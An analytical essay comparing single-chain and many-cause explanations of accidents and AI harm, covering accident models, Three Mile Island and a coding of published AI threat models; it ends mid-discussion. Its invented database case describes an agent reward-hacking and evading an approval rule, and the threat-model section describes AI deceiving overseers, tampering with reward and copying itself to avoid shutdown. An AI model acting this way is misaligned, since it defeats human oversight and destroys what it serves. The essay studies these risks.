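# Single-chain and many-cause explanations of how AI goes wrong

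## What makes an explanation single-chain or many-cause

People tend to explain how an AI system did harm, or how AI might cause a catastrophe, in one of two ways. Some give a single-chain explanation, which traces the harm to one dominant cause that set off everything after it, while others give a many-cause explanation, in which several separate problems did harm only in combination. Safety engineers have built rival accident models, or general theories of how accidents arise, around the same distinction, and philosophers and lawyers were arguing about it before computers existed. The choice of explanation affects what an investigator looks for and what a company repairs afterwards.

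In an invented case, a company uses an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) to free up space on its servers. The agent deletes the live customer database. The backup is also gone, and a rule that a person must approve every large deletion did not prevent the deletion. The company loses a year of orders.

In the scoring version of this story, the developers had trained the agent with a score based on how much storage it freed. The database was the largest thing on the servers and the backup was the next largest, so the agent deleted both. It lost points for waiting for approval, and during training it had learned to split a large deletion into small ones that fell under the limit. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success in a way its designers did not intend.

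In the coincidence version, the agent had no such habits. It misread a folder name and took the live database for an old test copy. The backup had stopped running a month earlier, when a password expired. The request for approval did go out, but the engineer on duty was ill, and the system let through any request that nobody answered within an hour.

The scoring version is a single-chain explanation, in which one dominant cause drives a sequence of steps to the bad outcome. The coincidence version is a many-cause explanation, in which several contributing factors arise separately and produce the outcome together, and none dominates. In both versions, a contributing factor is any condition that helped bring about the outcome, whether or not it was enough by itself.

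The philosopher David Lewis made nearly the same distinction in *Causal Explanation*. Someone explaining an event can trace a causal chain, in which each event is among the causes of the next. Or they can name several events that happened at about the same time, did not cause one another, and together caused the event. His example was a car crash with an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, so the history of the crash looks roughly like a tree, and an explanation can be true whether it follows one branch or lists causes from several. Unlike Lewis's distinction, the definitions above include a claim about whether one factor dominates, and that claim can be wrong.

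Asking whether every factor was necessary does not separate the two kinds of explanation, because every factor can be necessary in both. A working backup would have saved the orders in the coincidence version, but it would also have saved them in the scoring version, since a chain fails if any link is missing. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) borrows an example from epidemiology that shows the same thing. A lamp shines because it has a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any of the five is removed, the lamp goes out, whether or not one of them brought about the others.

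How the factors arose is more informative. In the scoring version, the missing backup and the useless approval rule both follow from the score. In the coincidence version, the password, the illness and the folder name have separate histories, and an investigator could learn all about one without learning anything about the rest. The classification can change as evidence comes in. Lewis supposes that his driver's childhood produced a reckless disposition that led to both the drinking and the bald tyre. The ice is still separate, but the drinking and the tyre now have a common cause, meaning one factor that makes several others, or several safeguards, fail together.

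Lawyers treat a causal chain as broken when an event with a separate origin intervenes. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) discusses an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. One man knocks another to the ground, and at that moment a tree falls and kills the second man. He would not have died without the blow, yet on Hart and Honoré's account the attacker caused the bruises but not the death, because the tree fell independently of the attack.

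### The dominance test

A factor can start a chain and still not dominate it, if the chain needed a lot of luck to reach its end. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, imagines that Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws the rock, and the bottle breaks. The breakage depended on the scratch, but people are reluctant to say that the scratch broke the bottle. Woodward explains this by calling the link between them sensitive, meaning that it disappears if Billy is away or never made the promise. The link between the rock's impact and the breakage is insensitive, because the rock would usually still break the bottle if it hit it a minute later or ten feet to the right.

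The dominance test combines that idea with the ordinary idea of necessity. A cause is dominant if the outcome stays likely when the cause is present and the other factors vary, but becomes unlikely when the cause is removed.

Woodward thinks the first question matters more in everyday judgement. The second matters too, as a case in *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965) shows. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent other members to do it. The crime is just as likely without Smith and Jones as with them, so they fail the test. The organisation, which Mackie mentions as a possible "deeper cause", probably passes.

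The score in the invented case also passes the test. If the backup had been in another building or the approval limit had been tighter, an agent trained on that score would probably still have destroyed something valuable before long. If the agent had been trained on a better score, nothing would have gone wrong that night. The misread folder name does not pass, because on most nights the company would only have had to spend an hour restoring files.

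The dominance test gives answers in degrees, and they depend on how far one lets the other factors vary. Woodward meets the same problem with sensitivity, and gives most weight to changes that are relevant and do not depart too far from what actually happened. Deciding which changes qualify takes judgement, so anyone who applies the test should say which variations they are considering. The length of the chain also counts against a candidate. Woodward points out that each link between Suzy's nose and the broken bottle is less sensitive than the whole connection. If each of five steps follows the one before it 90% of the time, a cause at the start leads to the outcome only 59% of the time.

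### Why "the" cause is a choice

Investigators often name a single cause, whether or not one dominated. They use "root cause" for the factor at which they stop investigating and which they treat as the origin of the event. John Stuart Mill called the way we pick out one cause "capricious" in *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). His example is a man who eats from a dish and dies. People say that the dish killed him, although his constitution and his state of health that day may have been just as necessary. Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, including the absence of anything that would have prevented the effect.

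He also explained the habit by pointing out that eating is an event, while a weak constitution is a state that may have lasted for years. The effect immediately follows the event that completes the set of conditions, so that event looks more like a cause than the other conditions do. By this reasoning, headlines would report the agent's deletion and not the password that expired a month before. But people do not always choose the last event. They say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post, which is an absence. When they want to hold a chairman responsible for a law, they say that his casting vote caused everything that followed from it, though it counted for no more than any other vote in favour.

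Mackie tried to state exactly what is true when someone names one cause among many. Experts say that a short-circuit caused a house fire. It was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. It was an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that was itself unnecessary but sufficient, and the initials give Mackie's name for it, an INUS condition. Write A for the short-circuit, B for the inflammable material and C for the lack of a sprinkler. The fire occurs if and only if

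(A and B and C) or (D and E and F) or …

where each bracket is a complete set with nothing superfluous in it.

In this formula, B and C have the same standing as A. To single out "the" cause, Mackie added a causal field, the background we take for granted when we ask a question. A dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life. But it cannot explain why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, because everyone in the comparison was exposed. Similarly, if the question is why this agent deleted a database when others trained on the same score did not, the score cannot be the answer, even if training on it made all of them much more likely to do so.

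According to Hart and Honoré, as described in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018), ordinary people choose as the cause either the condition that departs from the normal course of events or a free and deliberate human act. A fire needs oxygen, but people blame the dropped cigarette. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, they would blame the oxygen. What counts as normal also depends on who is asking. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while an international food authority, which compares India with other countries, may blame the government's failure to build up reserves.

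Summers finds that later psychological experiments support both principles as descriptions of how people judge. Lipton is less satisfied, because common factors can also be causes. Pneumonia is a common way for old people to die and still causes their deaths, and the drought and the empty stores would each help to explain the famine even if both happened every year. He would put more weight on whether a factor made the outcome more likely. For example, a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. He would not have been at the junction at that moment if he had not sped earlier, but the speeding did not make a crash more likely, so nobody would call it a cause.

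Lipton's objection matters for AI because a practice that every developer shares is normal by definition, so people who look for the abnormal condition will tend to overlook it, even where it would pass the dominance test. The purpose of the inquiry also affects which causes people choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, someone who wants to predict an outcome needs the whole set of conditions, while someone who wants to explain a past event or assign responsibility for it selects from the set.

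### Three factors, worked through

Numbers make the difference easier to see. Let there be three independent factors, A, B and C, each present 10% of the time.

If the outcome requires all three causes and they are independent, its chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A common cause behind the three could make that chance much higher. Removing any one of the three prevents the outcome every time, so each gets 100% of the blame and the shares add up to 300%. Wensink and colleagues use the same reasoning to get 500% for their lamp example, and they see nothing wrong with a total above 100%.

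If any one factor is enough to cause the outcome, the outcome is avoided only when all three are absent, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. The chance of the outcome is therefore 27.1%. Removing one factor lowers it to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, which prevents about 30% of cases. The three shares now add up to only about 90%, because in the remaining tenth of cases two or three factors were present and removing just one would not have prevented the outcome.

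No factor dominates in either arrangement, because each passes only half of the test. When all three are necessary, removing any one prevents the outcome, but the chance is only 1% even with A present. When any one is sufficient, A guarantees the outcome, but the chance is still 19% without it.

A small change makes A the dominant cause. Suppose the outcome requires A plus either B or C, and B and C are each present 90% of the time.

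| How the factors combine | Chance of the outcome | With A present | With A absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three necessary, each present 10% of the time | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| Any one sufficient, each present 10% of the time | 27.1% | 100% | 19% |
| A necessary, plus B or C; A present 10% of the time, B and C 90% | 9.9% | 99% | 0% |

In the last row, A passes both halves. B and C still contribute, and an investigator will find at least one of them in every case, but neither makes much difference to whether the outcome occurs.

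Wensink and colleagues would object to the word "dominant". They deny that there is a "most causative cause", since an animal's death by predation requires both a predator and prey. They are right about a single completed event, and the 300% reflects this. But the dominance test concerns a range of cases, and their own example of phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease, shows that factors can differ in how much variation they account for across a range. The disease requires a mutated gene and a diet that contains a certain amino acid. Everyone on Earth eats the amino acid, so the gene accounts for all the variation in who falls ill. On an imaginary planet where everyone has the mutation and only some people eat the amino acid, diet accounts for all of it. Wensink and colleagues conclude that such rankings are local and that general statements about causes are more interesting. They are right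 that the rankings are local, because whether a cause dominates depends on how common the other factors are, and it can stop dominating when they become rarer. The dominant cause is also not always the one to treat, since doctors on Earth treat phenylketonuria through diet.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

Writers on AI risk often sort arguments by a different but similar-sounding distinction, between conjunctive and disjunctive arguments. The conclusion of a conjunctive argument needs all of several claims to be true, while the conclusion of a disjunctive argument follows if any one of them is true. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, applies the terms to models of catastrophe. It points out that a conjunction is at most as probable as its least probable part, and a disjunction is at least as probable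 as its most probable part. The page adds that a real disaster can mix the two, for instance by following from A and B together or from C alone.

This distinction concerns the logic of claims and is independent of the causal one. Someone who predicted the scoring version in advance would argue conjunctively that the developers will choose a bad score, the agent will learn to evade approval, and it will reach the backup. Someone who predicted the coincidence version would also argue conjunctively, from the folder name, the password and the unanswered request. The two arguments have the same logical form, but only the first describes a chain with a dominant cause.

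A disjunctive argument can likewise rest on a single cause. Mackie describes a cricket team whose wicket-keeper, also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He cannot bat in the second innings, and the substitute wicket-keeper drops a vital catch. The argument that the team would lose is disjunctive, because either the missing batsman or the dropped catch would have been enough to lose the match, but the same injury led to both.

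## Three Mile Island and the dispute over accident models

Safety engineers were choosing between single-chain and many-cause explanations of accidents long before anyone applied either to AI. They have argued for more than forty years about the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes it in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* as the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, although the radiation that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

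### How the reactor melted

In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. The core keeps producing heat long after the nuclear reaction stops, so it must stay under water even when the reactor is off.

At about four in the morning the main feedwater pumps stopped. Backup pumps started, but staff had closed two valves in the backup lines for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them, so no feedwater reached the steam generators. An operator noticed the closed valves eight minutes later.

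Meanwhile pressure had built up in the reactor. A relief valve opened to let some of it out, and the reactor shut itself down, all within about ten seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. Engineers had added this indicator after the valve failed once before, but they had connected it to the signal for closing the valve, not to the valve itself.

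Emergency pumps came on automatically after two minutes and began forcing water into the reactor, but the operators cut them back because the water was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the pressure steady. They had learned never to let this tank fill up, because that can damage the system. They took the rising level to mean that the reactor had too much water, but steam forming around the core was pushing the level up while the core lost water. No instrument measured the water in the core. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and at one point the computer that printed out readings was an hour and a half behind. By the time a newly arrived supervisor had a second valve closed to stop the leak, the top of the core was already out of the water, and about half of the core melted.

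A very similar accident had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. As the sociologist Charles Perrow recounts in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators also cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only about 9% capacity, and they found the stuck valve before the core was damaged. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to send every plant clear instructions to leave the pumps on, but no instructions went out.

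Other investigators blamed the operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but denied that their error was the fundamental cause. Their training had paid little attention to serious accidents, their written procedures were confusing enough to lead them to act as they did, and some key indicators were out of their sight. The Commission thought these deficiencies made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable".

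The operators' decision passes only half of the dominance test. Without it, the core would probably have survived, but the operators at Davis-Besse made the same decision with their reactor at low power, and it did no damage. The fact that two crews made the same mistake also suggests that its cause was something they shared.

### Five accident models

Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, published the oldest of the five models in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He came to picture an accident as a row of falling dominoes: a person's background, a personal fault such as recklessness, an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Heinrich attributed 88% of industrial accidents to unsafe acts. He proposed removing the middle domino, the unsafe act or the hazard, so that the earlier dominoes could not knock over the later ones. At Three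 Mile Island, that would have meant a more reliable relief valve and operators who knew not to cut back the pumps.

Babcock & Wilcox gave much the same explanation at a press conference two months after the accident. The company said that one valve had failed, that the plant could cope with that, and that the operators had not followed correct procedures. Perrow thought owners like this kind of explanation because it implies that they can fix the problem and keep the plant. He also pointed out that some of the company's experts had shared the operators' fear of a full pressurizer, which was one reason the warning memo had stalled.

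#### Normal accidents

Perrow argued instead that Three Mile Island was a "normal accident", one that the system's design makes inevitable. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he named two properties that together produce such accidents. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. It has tight coupling if a disturbance spreads quickly and there is little slack to stop it. The steam generators at Three Mile Island, for example, could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in some rival designs.

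Perrow gave little weight to the event that set off the accident, which was probably a faulty valve that let water into a purification system, because some other small failure could have set it off too. He also doubted that training could help much, because the number of possible combinations of failures is nearly limitless and the industry trained its operators for single failures. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told plants to keep the emergency pumps on. According to Perrow, doing so proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the company went back to something closer to the old instructions. He favored replacing nuclear power with less dangerous sources of energy.

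Perrow's account is a many-cause explanation of the accident itself, since no individual failure dominates. It is closer to a single-cause explanation of why such accidents happen. If he is right, complexity and tight coupling together pass the dominance test, because a serious accident stays likely whichever part fails but becomes unlikely in a simpler or slower system.

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) concluded that it was not. He argued that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain the accident, as they do a wide variety of other disasters, whereas Perrow's theory seems to fit few accidents. He also thought Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that the management explanation does this just as well.

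The warnings are good evidence for Hopkins. Besides the memo, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described the dynamics of the accident in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. Perrow knew about both documents. He replied that warnings stand out only in hindsight, and that the NRC was already receiving some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. This is a fair account of the NRC's difficulty, but a weaker excuse for Babcock & Wilcox, whose own engineer had investigated Davis-Besse and which sent his colleagues' memo to every plant soon after the accident. This accident looks preventable, but Perrow's broader claim could still be true, because blocking one combination of failures does not prevent the others.

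Perrow also forecast another sixteen or so serious accidents or near accidents within five years. The forecast is hard to score because so much depends on what counts as a near accident, but no American commercial plant has had a worse accident since Three Mile Island. The reforms he called useful but minor may have helped more than he expected.

#### Swiss cheese

James Reason, a British psychologist, pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Some holes are mistakes by front-line workers, and these open and close quickly. Others come from decisions about design, staffing or maintenance, and may stay open for years. Harm occurs only when holes in every slice line up. Every hole counts as a cause, and the remedy is to close holes, particularly the long-lasting ones, and to add slices. Engineers call this use of several safeguards defence in depth.

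At Three Mile Island, the slices would include the backup feedwater, the valve indicator, the operators' training and the regulator's review of earlier accidents. The President's Commission found that the utility, its suppliers and the NRC shared the misunderstanding that misled the operators. With a common cause like this, it takes less bad luck for so many holes to line up than the picture suggests. In the earlier example of three factors, a common cause could raise the chance of a joint failure from 0.1% to as much as 10%.

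Safety researchers disagree about whether the Swiss cheese model gives a single-chain or a many-cause explanation. Nancy Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) groups it with Heinrich's dominoes as a linear chain of failure events. Reason and two colleagues wrote in 2006 that it describes an unlikely conjunction of contributing factors from different levels of a system, which would make it a many-cause model. The disagreement is partly due to the model having no single version. Reason's first model of organisational accidents came ten years before the Swiss cheese, and according to Larouzee's *Good and bad reasons* (2020), he published many variants in between.

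#### Drift and control

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen was more interested in how an organisation comes to be one mistake away from an accident. In a 1997 paper he argued that pressure to save money and effort gradually moves everyone's ordinary work towards the boundary of what is safe. Eventually a normal variation in one person's behaviour crosses that boundary, and if that person had not crossed it, someone else probably would have. He traced this process with a diagram called an AcciMap, which links decisions and events across six levels, from the government down to the equipment. He thought that making the boundary visible to the people working near it would do more good than correcting individual errors.

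Several details of Three Mile Island fit this account. The relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so readings from its drain pipe were no longer reliable. The operators were bypassing a tank that had burst a safety disc. Perrow lists these among the plant's many existing faults and adds that such conditions are fairly normal in industry. But a list of faults on one day does not show drift without evidence that the plant had been in better condition earlier.

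Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety depends on constraints, such as "the core must stay under water", and on controllers, the people and machines that enforce them. Each controller needs a way to act, feedback from the process it controls, and an accurate model of that process. Accidents happen when controllers don't enforce the constraints, often because their model of the process is wrong.

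An accident can happen without any component failing. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software had worked as specified. At Three Mile Island a valve did break, but the indicator that misled the operators worked as its designers had wired it. The operators had a false model of the reactor, and their instruments gave them little reason to change it. The control panel showed pressure and temperature, but did not directly show that the combination meant the water was boiling. Investigators using Leveson's model would recommend that the company improve that feedback. They would also examine the beliefs and feedback of managers and regulators, who had a false model of what the operators would do.

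### Several models on one derailment

Retelling Three Mile Island in five ways shows that the models are flexible, but not whether an investigator using one would learn anything the others would miss. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compares three models by applying each to the same railway accident. On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people. The bars that held the movable rails in position had failed one after another, and a manager who had volunteered to inspect the track five days earlier had forgotten to check the points.

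Underwood analysed the derailment with an Australian version of the Swiss cheese model and with STAMP, and Waterson drew the AcciMap. Both worked from the official investigation report.

| Model | What the analysis brought out | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese (Australian version) | Few individual errors and many weak safeguards, which often went back to how Network Rail, the track's owner, managed maintenance | Missing feedback to managers, and the context of their decisions |
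| AcciMap | How management decisions, such as limits on access to the track, reached the missed inspection | Missing feedback to managers; the level for national government stayed empty |
| STAMP | Who was responsible for what, and which information was missing; for example, the signalling system could not detect the failed points | A simple diagram; any finding on whether reorganisation since 2002 had raised the risk |

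The three accounts agree on the main points. All of them trace the forgotten inspection and the condition of the points to the way Network Rail managed maintenance. The STAMP analysis took about twice as long as the others. Underwood and Waterson conclude that the Swiss cheese model is still usable and that the newer methods evolved from it. But the study's design made agreement likely, because the official investigators had already decided which facts to collect. The study compares ways of organising evidence, so it reveals little about what investigators trained in each model would have looked for at the site.

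In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that all of them assumed a fairly elaborate form of the linear model. They argued that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions they start with, and called this the "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" principle. Those causes then become the list of things to fix. Because the study examined manuals, it shows what investigators were told to look for, but not how far good ones went beyond their instructions.

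Analysts who use the same model also do not agree very well. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues examined AcciMap, STAMP's accident-analysis procedure and a newer method, AcciNet, and found only weak to moderate correlations for all three. Analysts agreed with one another significantly more when they used STAMP. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, a companion study of whether the methods give correct answers, the same researchers say that safety professionals will need more evidence before they can use the methods with confidence. Two reports on an accident may therefore disagree because of differences in the model, the analyst or the facts.

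### When to stop looking

Underwood and Waterson write that the natural next step in analysing the Grayrigg derailment would have been to ask why the problems at Network Rail and its regulator existed, but the official report did not go that far, so they lacked the evidence to answer.

An investigator can always look for a further cause. The core at Three Mile Island melted because the operators cut back the pumps. They had misread the pressurizer, partly because nobody had told them about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse. A memo about it had gone to a customer service office that was busy with more pressing matters, including new safety standards from the NRC. One could go on to ask why the NRC was issuing so many standards, and eventually why the United States was building reactors at all. Each answer is a real contributing factor, and an investigator could have reported any of them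 as the root cause.

Investigators therefore need a stopping rule, whether or not they state it. Rasmussen observed that they stop when the evidence runs out, or when they reach something familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, or something they know how to fix. The last two depend on the investigator as much as on the accident, so an engineer may stop at the indicator and a lawyer at the person who broke a rule.

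A long list of contributing factors is therefore poor evidence that an accident had many causes of similar weight, because an inquiry with more money and time will produce a longer list whatever happened. Investigators who name a single root cause may just have stopped early. Neither kind of report is enough to tell whether one factor dominated unless someone also applies the dominance test.

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason suggested that the search for factors remote in time and place from an accident had gone too far, although his own model had done much to encourage it. He argued that the people who run the system usually cannot control such factors. The same factors are also present in many organisations that have no accident, so they do not explain why a particular organisation had one.

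The last objection is strong if the question is why the accident happened at this plant and not at another, but weaker if the question is how to have fewer accidents, because a condition that every plant shares can still be a cause, like pneumonia in Lipton's example. Comparing plants that had accidents with plants that did not will never reveal such a condition. One would have to compare the industry with another industry, or with itself before and after a change.

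### From reactors to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. Dobbe complains that AI safety researchers have mostly studied the technical component, meaning the model, its data and its objective, and neglected the people and institutions around it. One of his cases is the death of Joshua Brown in 2016, when his Tesla, with "Autopilot" on, drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky, so neither braked. Federal investigators found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system could not have identified a crossing lorry. Dobbe infers that two constraints were missing. The car should have prevented long periods of inattention, and Tesla should have either made the system able to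 detect crossing lorries or restricted it to places where missing one could not be dangerous.

His other main case was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved no crash to investigate. The authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into heavy debt and lost their homes. In Leveson's terms, the officials were controlling a process with no model of what a false accusation does to a family and too little feedback to find out. This seems a better use of STAMP than the Tesla case, where federal investigators had already found the main problems without it.

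In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that accidents arise from a combination of contributing factors, not from a chain. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy, and the title alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars.) They draw six lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger: organisations underestimate risks, reward people for ignoring them, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. One of their examples of a blamed operator is the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash. They side with Leveson against Perrow, who feared that extra safeguards just add complexity. They think a safeguard can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system, but that a redesign that removes the hazard is better.

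One of Kroll and colleagues' examples fits a single-chain explanation better. An American healthcare algorithm predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues present this as a case of poor risk perception, since the developers were worried about bias and still missed it. But the choice of cost as the target comes close to passing the dominance test. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues, who discovered the problem, reported in 2019 that a target combining health with cost reduced the bias by 84%. This technical change to one component removed most of the harm, even though the unequal spending remained.

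Kroll and colleagues also reject the debate about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They refuse to treat AI as "a disaster in itself" or to start from hypothetical future inventions, particularly when this distracts from how risk arises in real systems. A good argument for their position is that an AI model does nothing until people connect it to something, give it permissions and decide which warnings to ignore, so any catastrophe would involve organisations with the weaknesses Kroll and colleagues describe. They are also right that a good score on a safety benchmark does not show that a system is safe in use.

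None of this shows that the catastrophic risk is small. Kroll and colleagues cite, as evidence against the people who worry about it, a study which found that the AI safety community had settled on a narrow set of technical solutions. That is a criticism of the community's remedies, and people can propose poor remedies for a real danger. It is also legitimate in safety science to study accidents that have not happened yet. The Tennessee Valley Authority engineer's report on reactors like those at Three Mile Island was a hypothetical analysis, and the industry should have taken it more seriously. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend working through disaster scenarios before deployment, and want companies to employ "pathological thinkers" who look for the worst case.

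Their framework can also describe the danger they set aside. The people most worried about catastrophe often worry about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intended. In STAMP, a misaligned system is a controller with the wrong goal, and Dobbe puts the goal first among the four conditions for control. Unlike a nuclear plant's relief valve, which cannot learn to get around an inspection, the agent in the invented database case learned to get around its approval rule. If a real system did the same, its developers would need to know which safeguards still worked while the system was trying to evade them, and they could not find that out without studying the model itself.

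## How many published threat models rest on one chain

A threat model is a detailed account of how AI could cause serious harm. *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) summarises ten of them for DeepMind's AGI safety team. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) All ten describe how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. To choose better research projects, the team sorted them by what goes wrong technically and by how that leads to disaster.

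### DeepMind's two axes

The technical cause can be specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation. In specification gaming, which is close to reward hacking, the training rewards behaviour that a competent and well-meaning AI would have avoided. In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards were right, but the system competently pursues some other goal in situations unlike its training. The agent in the invented database case gamed its specification, because its score rewarded deleting useful files. If the score had been faultless and the agent had started deleting useful files only after the company moved it to unfamiliar servers, that would have been goal misgeneralisation.

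Catastrophe can come from misaligned power-seeking, in which a system gathers power because power helps with almost any goal, or from an interaction of multiple systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop. The team expected many AI systems to exist in any realistic future, so involving many systems was not enough to put a threat model in the second category.

Five of the ten threat models combine both technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, with power-seeking. Two go from goal misgeneralisation to power-seeking, one from specification gaming to power-seeking, and two from specification gaming to interaction.

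Team members also considered which threat model would most likely explain an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, if one happened. They settled on a model in the largest group. In it, a system learns to choose actions by their consequences, ends up with goals its designers did not intend, seeks power, and deceives the people overseeing it. They concluded that alignment researchers agree more about the sources of risk than their disputes suggest, but disagree about how hard the problem is to solve.

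### Applying the dominance test

The dominance test can be turned into a rule for deciding whether one cause dominates, which neither axis shows. A threat model counts as single-chain if, by its author's reasoning, one factor makes catastrophe likely across the circumstances the author thinks realistic, and removing that factor makes catastrophe unlikely. Otherwise it counts as many-cause. The rule concerns the structure of an argument, so a weak argument can still be a single chain.

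Five models combine both technical causes. The team notes that each of these models would still hold without one of the causes, so neither cause can be the dominant one. They are like Smith and Jones in Mackie's example, whose organisation would have sent someone else. A capable system with unintended goals, which both causes produce, is the better candidate.

The ten threat models come from Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Nate Soares, Evan Hubinger, Andrew Critch, Michael Cohen and his colleagues, and Paul Christiano, who wrote two.

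| Threat model | Best candidate for a dominant cause | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Misaligned systems that seek power | Single-chain |
| Ngo | Unintended goals that training reinforces once a system understands its own situation | Single-chain |
| Shah | A capable planner with an unintended goal that more resources always serve | Single-chain |
| Soares | Abilities that carry over to new situations when alignment does not | Single-chain |
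| Hubinger | Training that favours systems which only pretend to be aligned | Single-chain |
| Cohen and colleagues | An agent that learns to tamper with its own reward | Single-chain |
| Cotra | Training on human feedback, scaled up | Single-chain, borderline |
| Christiano, on influence-seeking | Training that favours systems which seek influence | Single-chain, borderline |
| Critch | Competition between companies | Many-cause, borderline |
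| Christiano, on easily measured goals | AI that is best at goals people can easily measure | Many-cause |

By this rule, eight of the ten are single-chain.

Shah's threat model is one of the clearest. He pictures training as a crude search that changes a program at random, keeps the change if the program scores better, and repeats this a huge number of times. He argues that any likely route to AGI will resemble this search closely enough to share its dangers. The search favours programs that plan, because planning helps with hard tasks. Suppose such a planner ends up wanting as many paperclips as possible. It could print gibberish, which makes no paperclips. It could order a million paperclips with its designer's money, but then someone would switch it off. Or it could obey while secretly looking for security holes, copy itself to other data centres, and make sure nobody can ever switch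 it off. The last plan yields by far the most paperclips, so the planner chooses it.

In Shah's account, different training methods and tasks lead to the same result. The planner would lose its reason to take power if people shared its goal, or if extra resources did not help it reach that goal. Kenton and colleagues object that the last plan is much more complicated than the others, so a system may be less likely to think of it. That makes the chain less probable, but the threat model still depends on that one chain.

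Hubinger considers two theories of how training works, one in which the outcome depends heavily on the order in which a system learns things and one in which it does not, and argues that deceptive systems are the more likely result under both. Cohen and his colleagues describe a system that gets its reward through a thermometer, works out that the reward depends on the thermometer's reading, not the room's temperature, and tampers with the thermometer. Their argument requires all seven of its assumptions to hold, as Carlsmith's requires all six of its premises, but it still describes a single chain because the assumptions together lead to one event.

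Cotra's model is harder to classify. She assumes that companies race to build powerful models, that training on human feedback is enough to produce them, and that companies take only basic precautions. The first and third assumptions are about companies and have little to do with how training works. She also lists stronger precautions that might help, such as examining a model's internal workings to select for good motives. The training method is therefore the main cause only while precautions stay basic, much as the gene for phenylketonuria is the main cause of that disease only because everyone eats the amino acid phenylalanine. Cotra argues that precautions will stay basic because most AI researchers and executives do not think the risk is high, and because basic measures are enough to make a model look safe. Her model counts as single-chain if she is right about this, but as many-cause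 for anyone who expects companies to be more careful.

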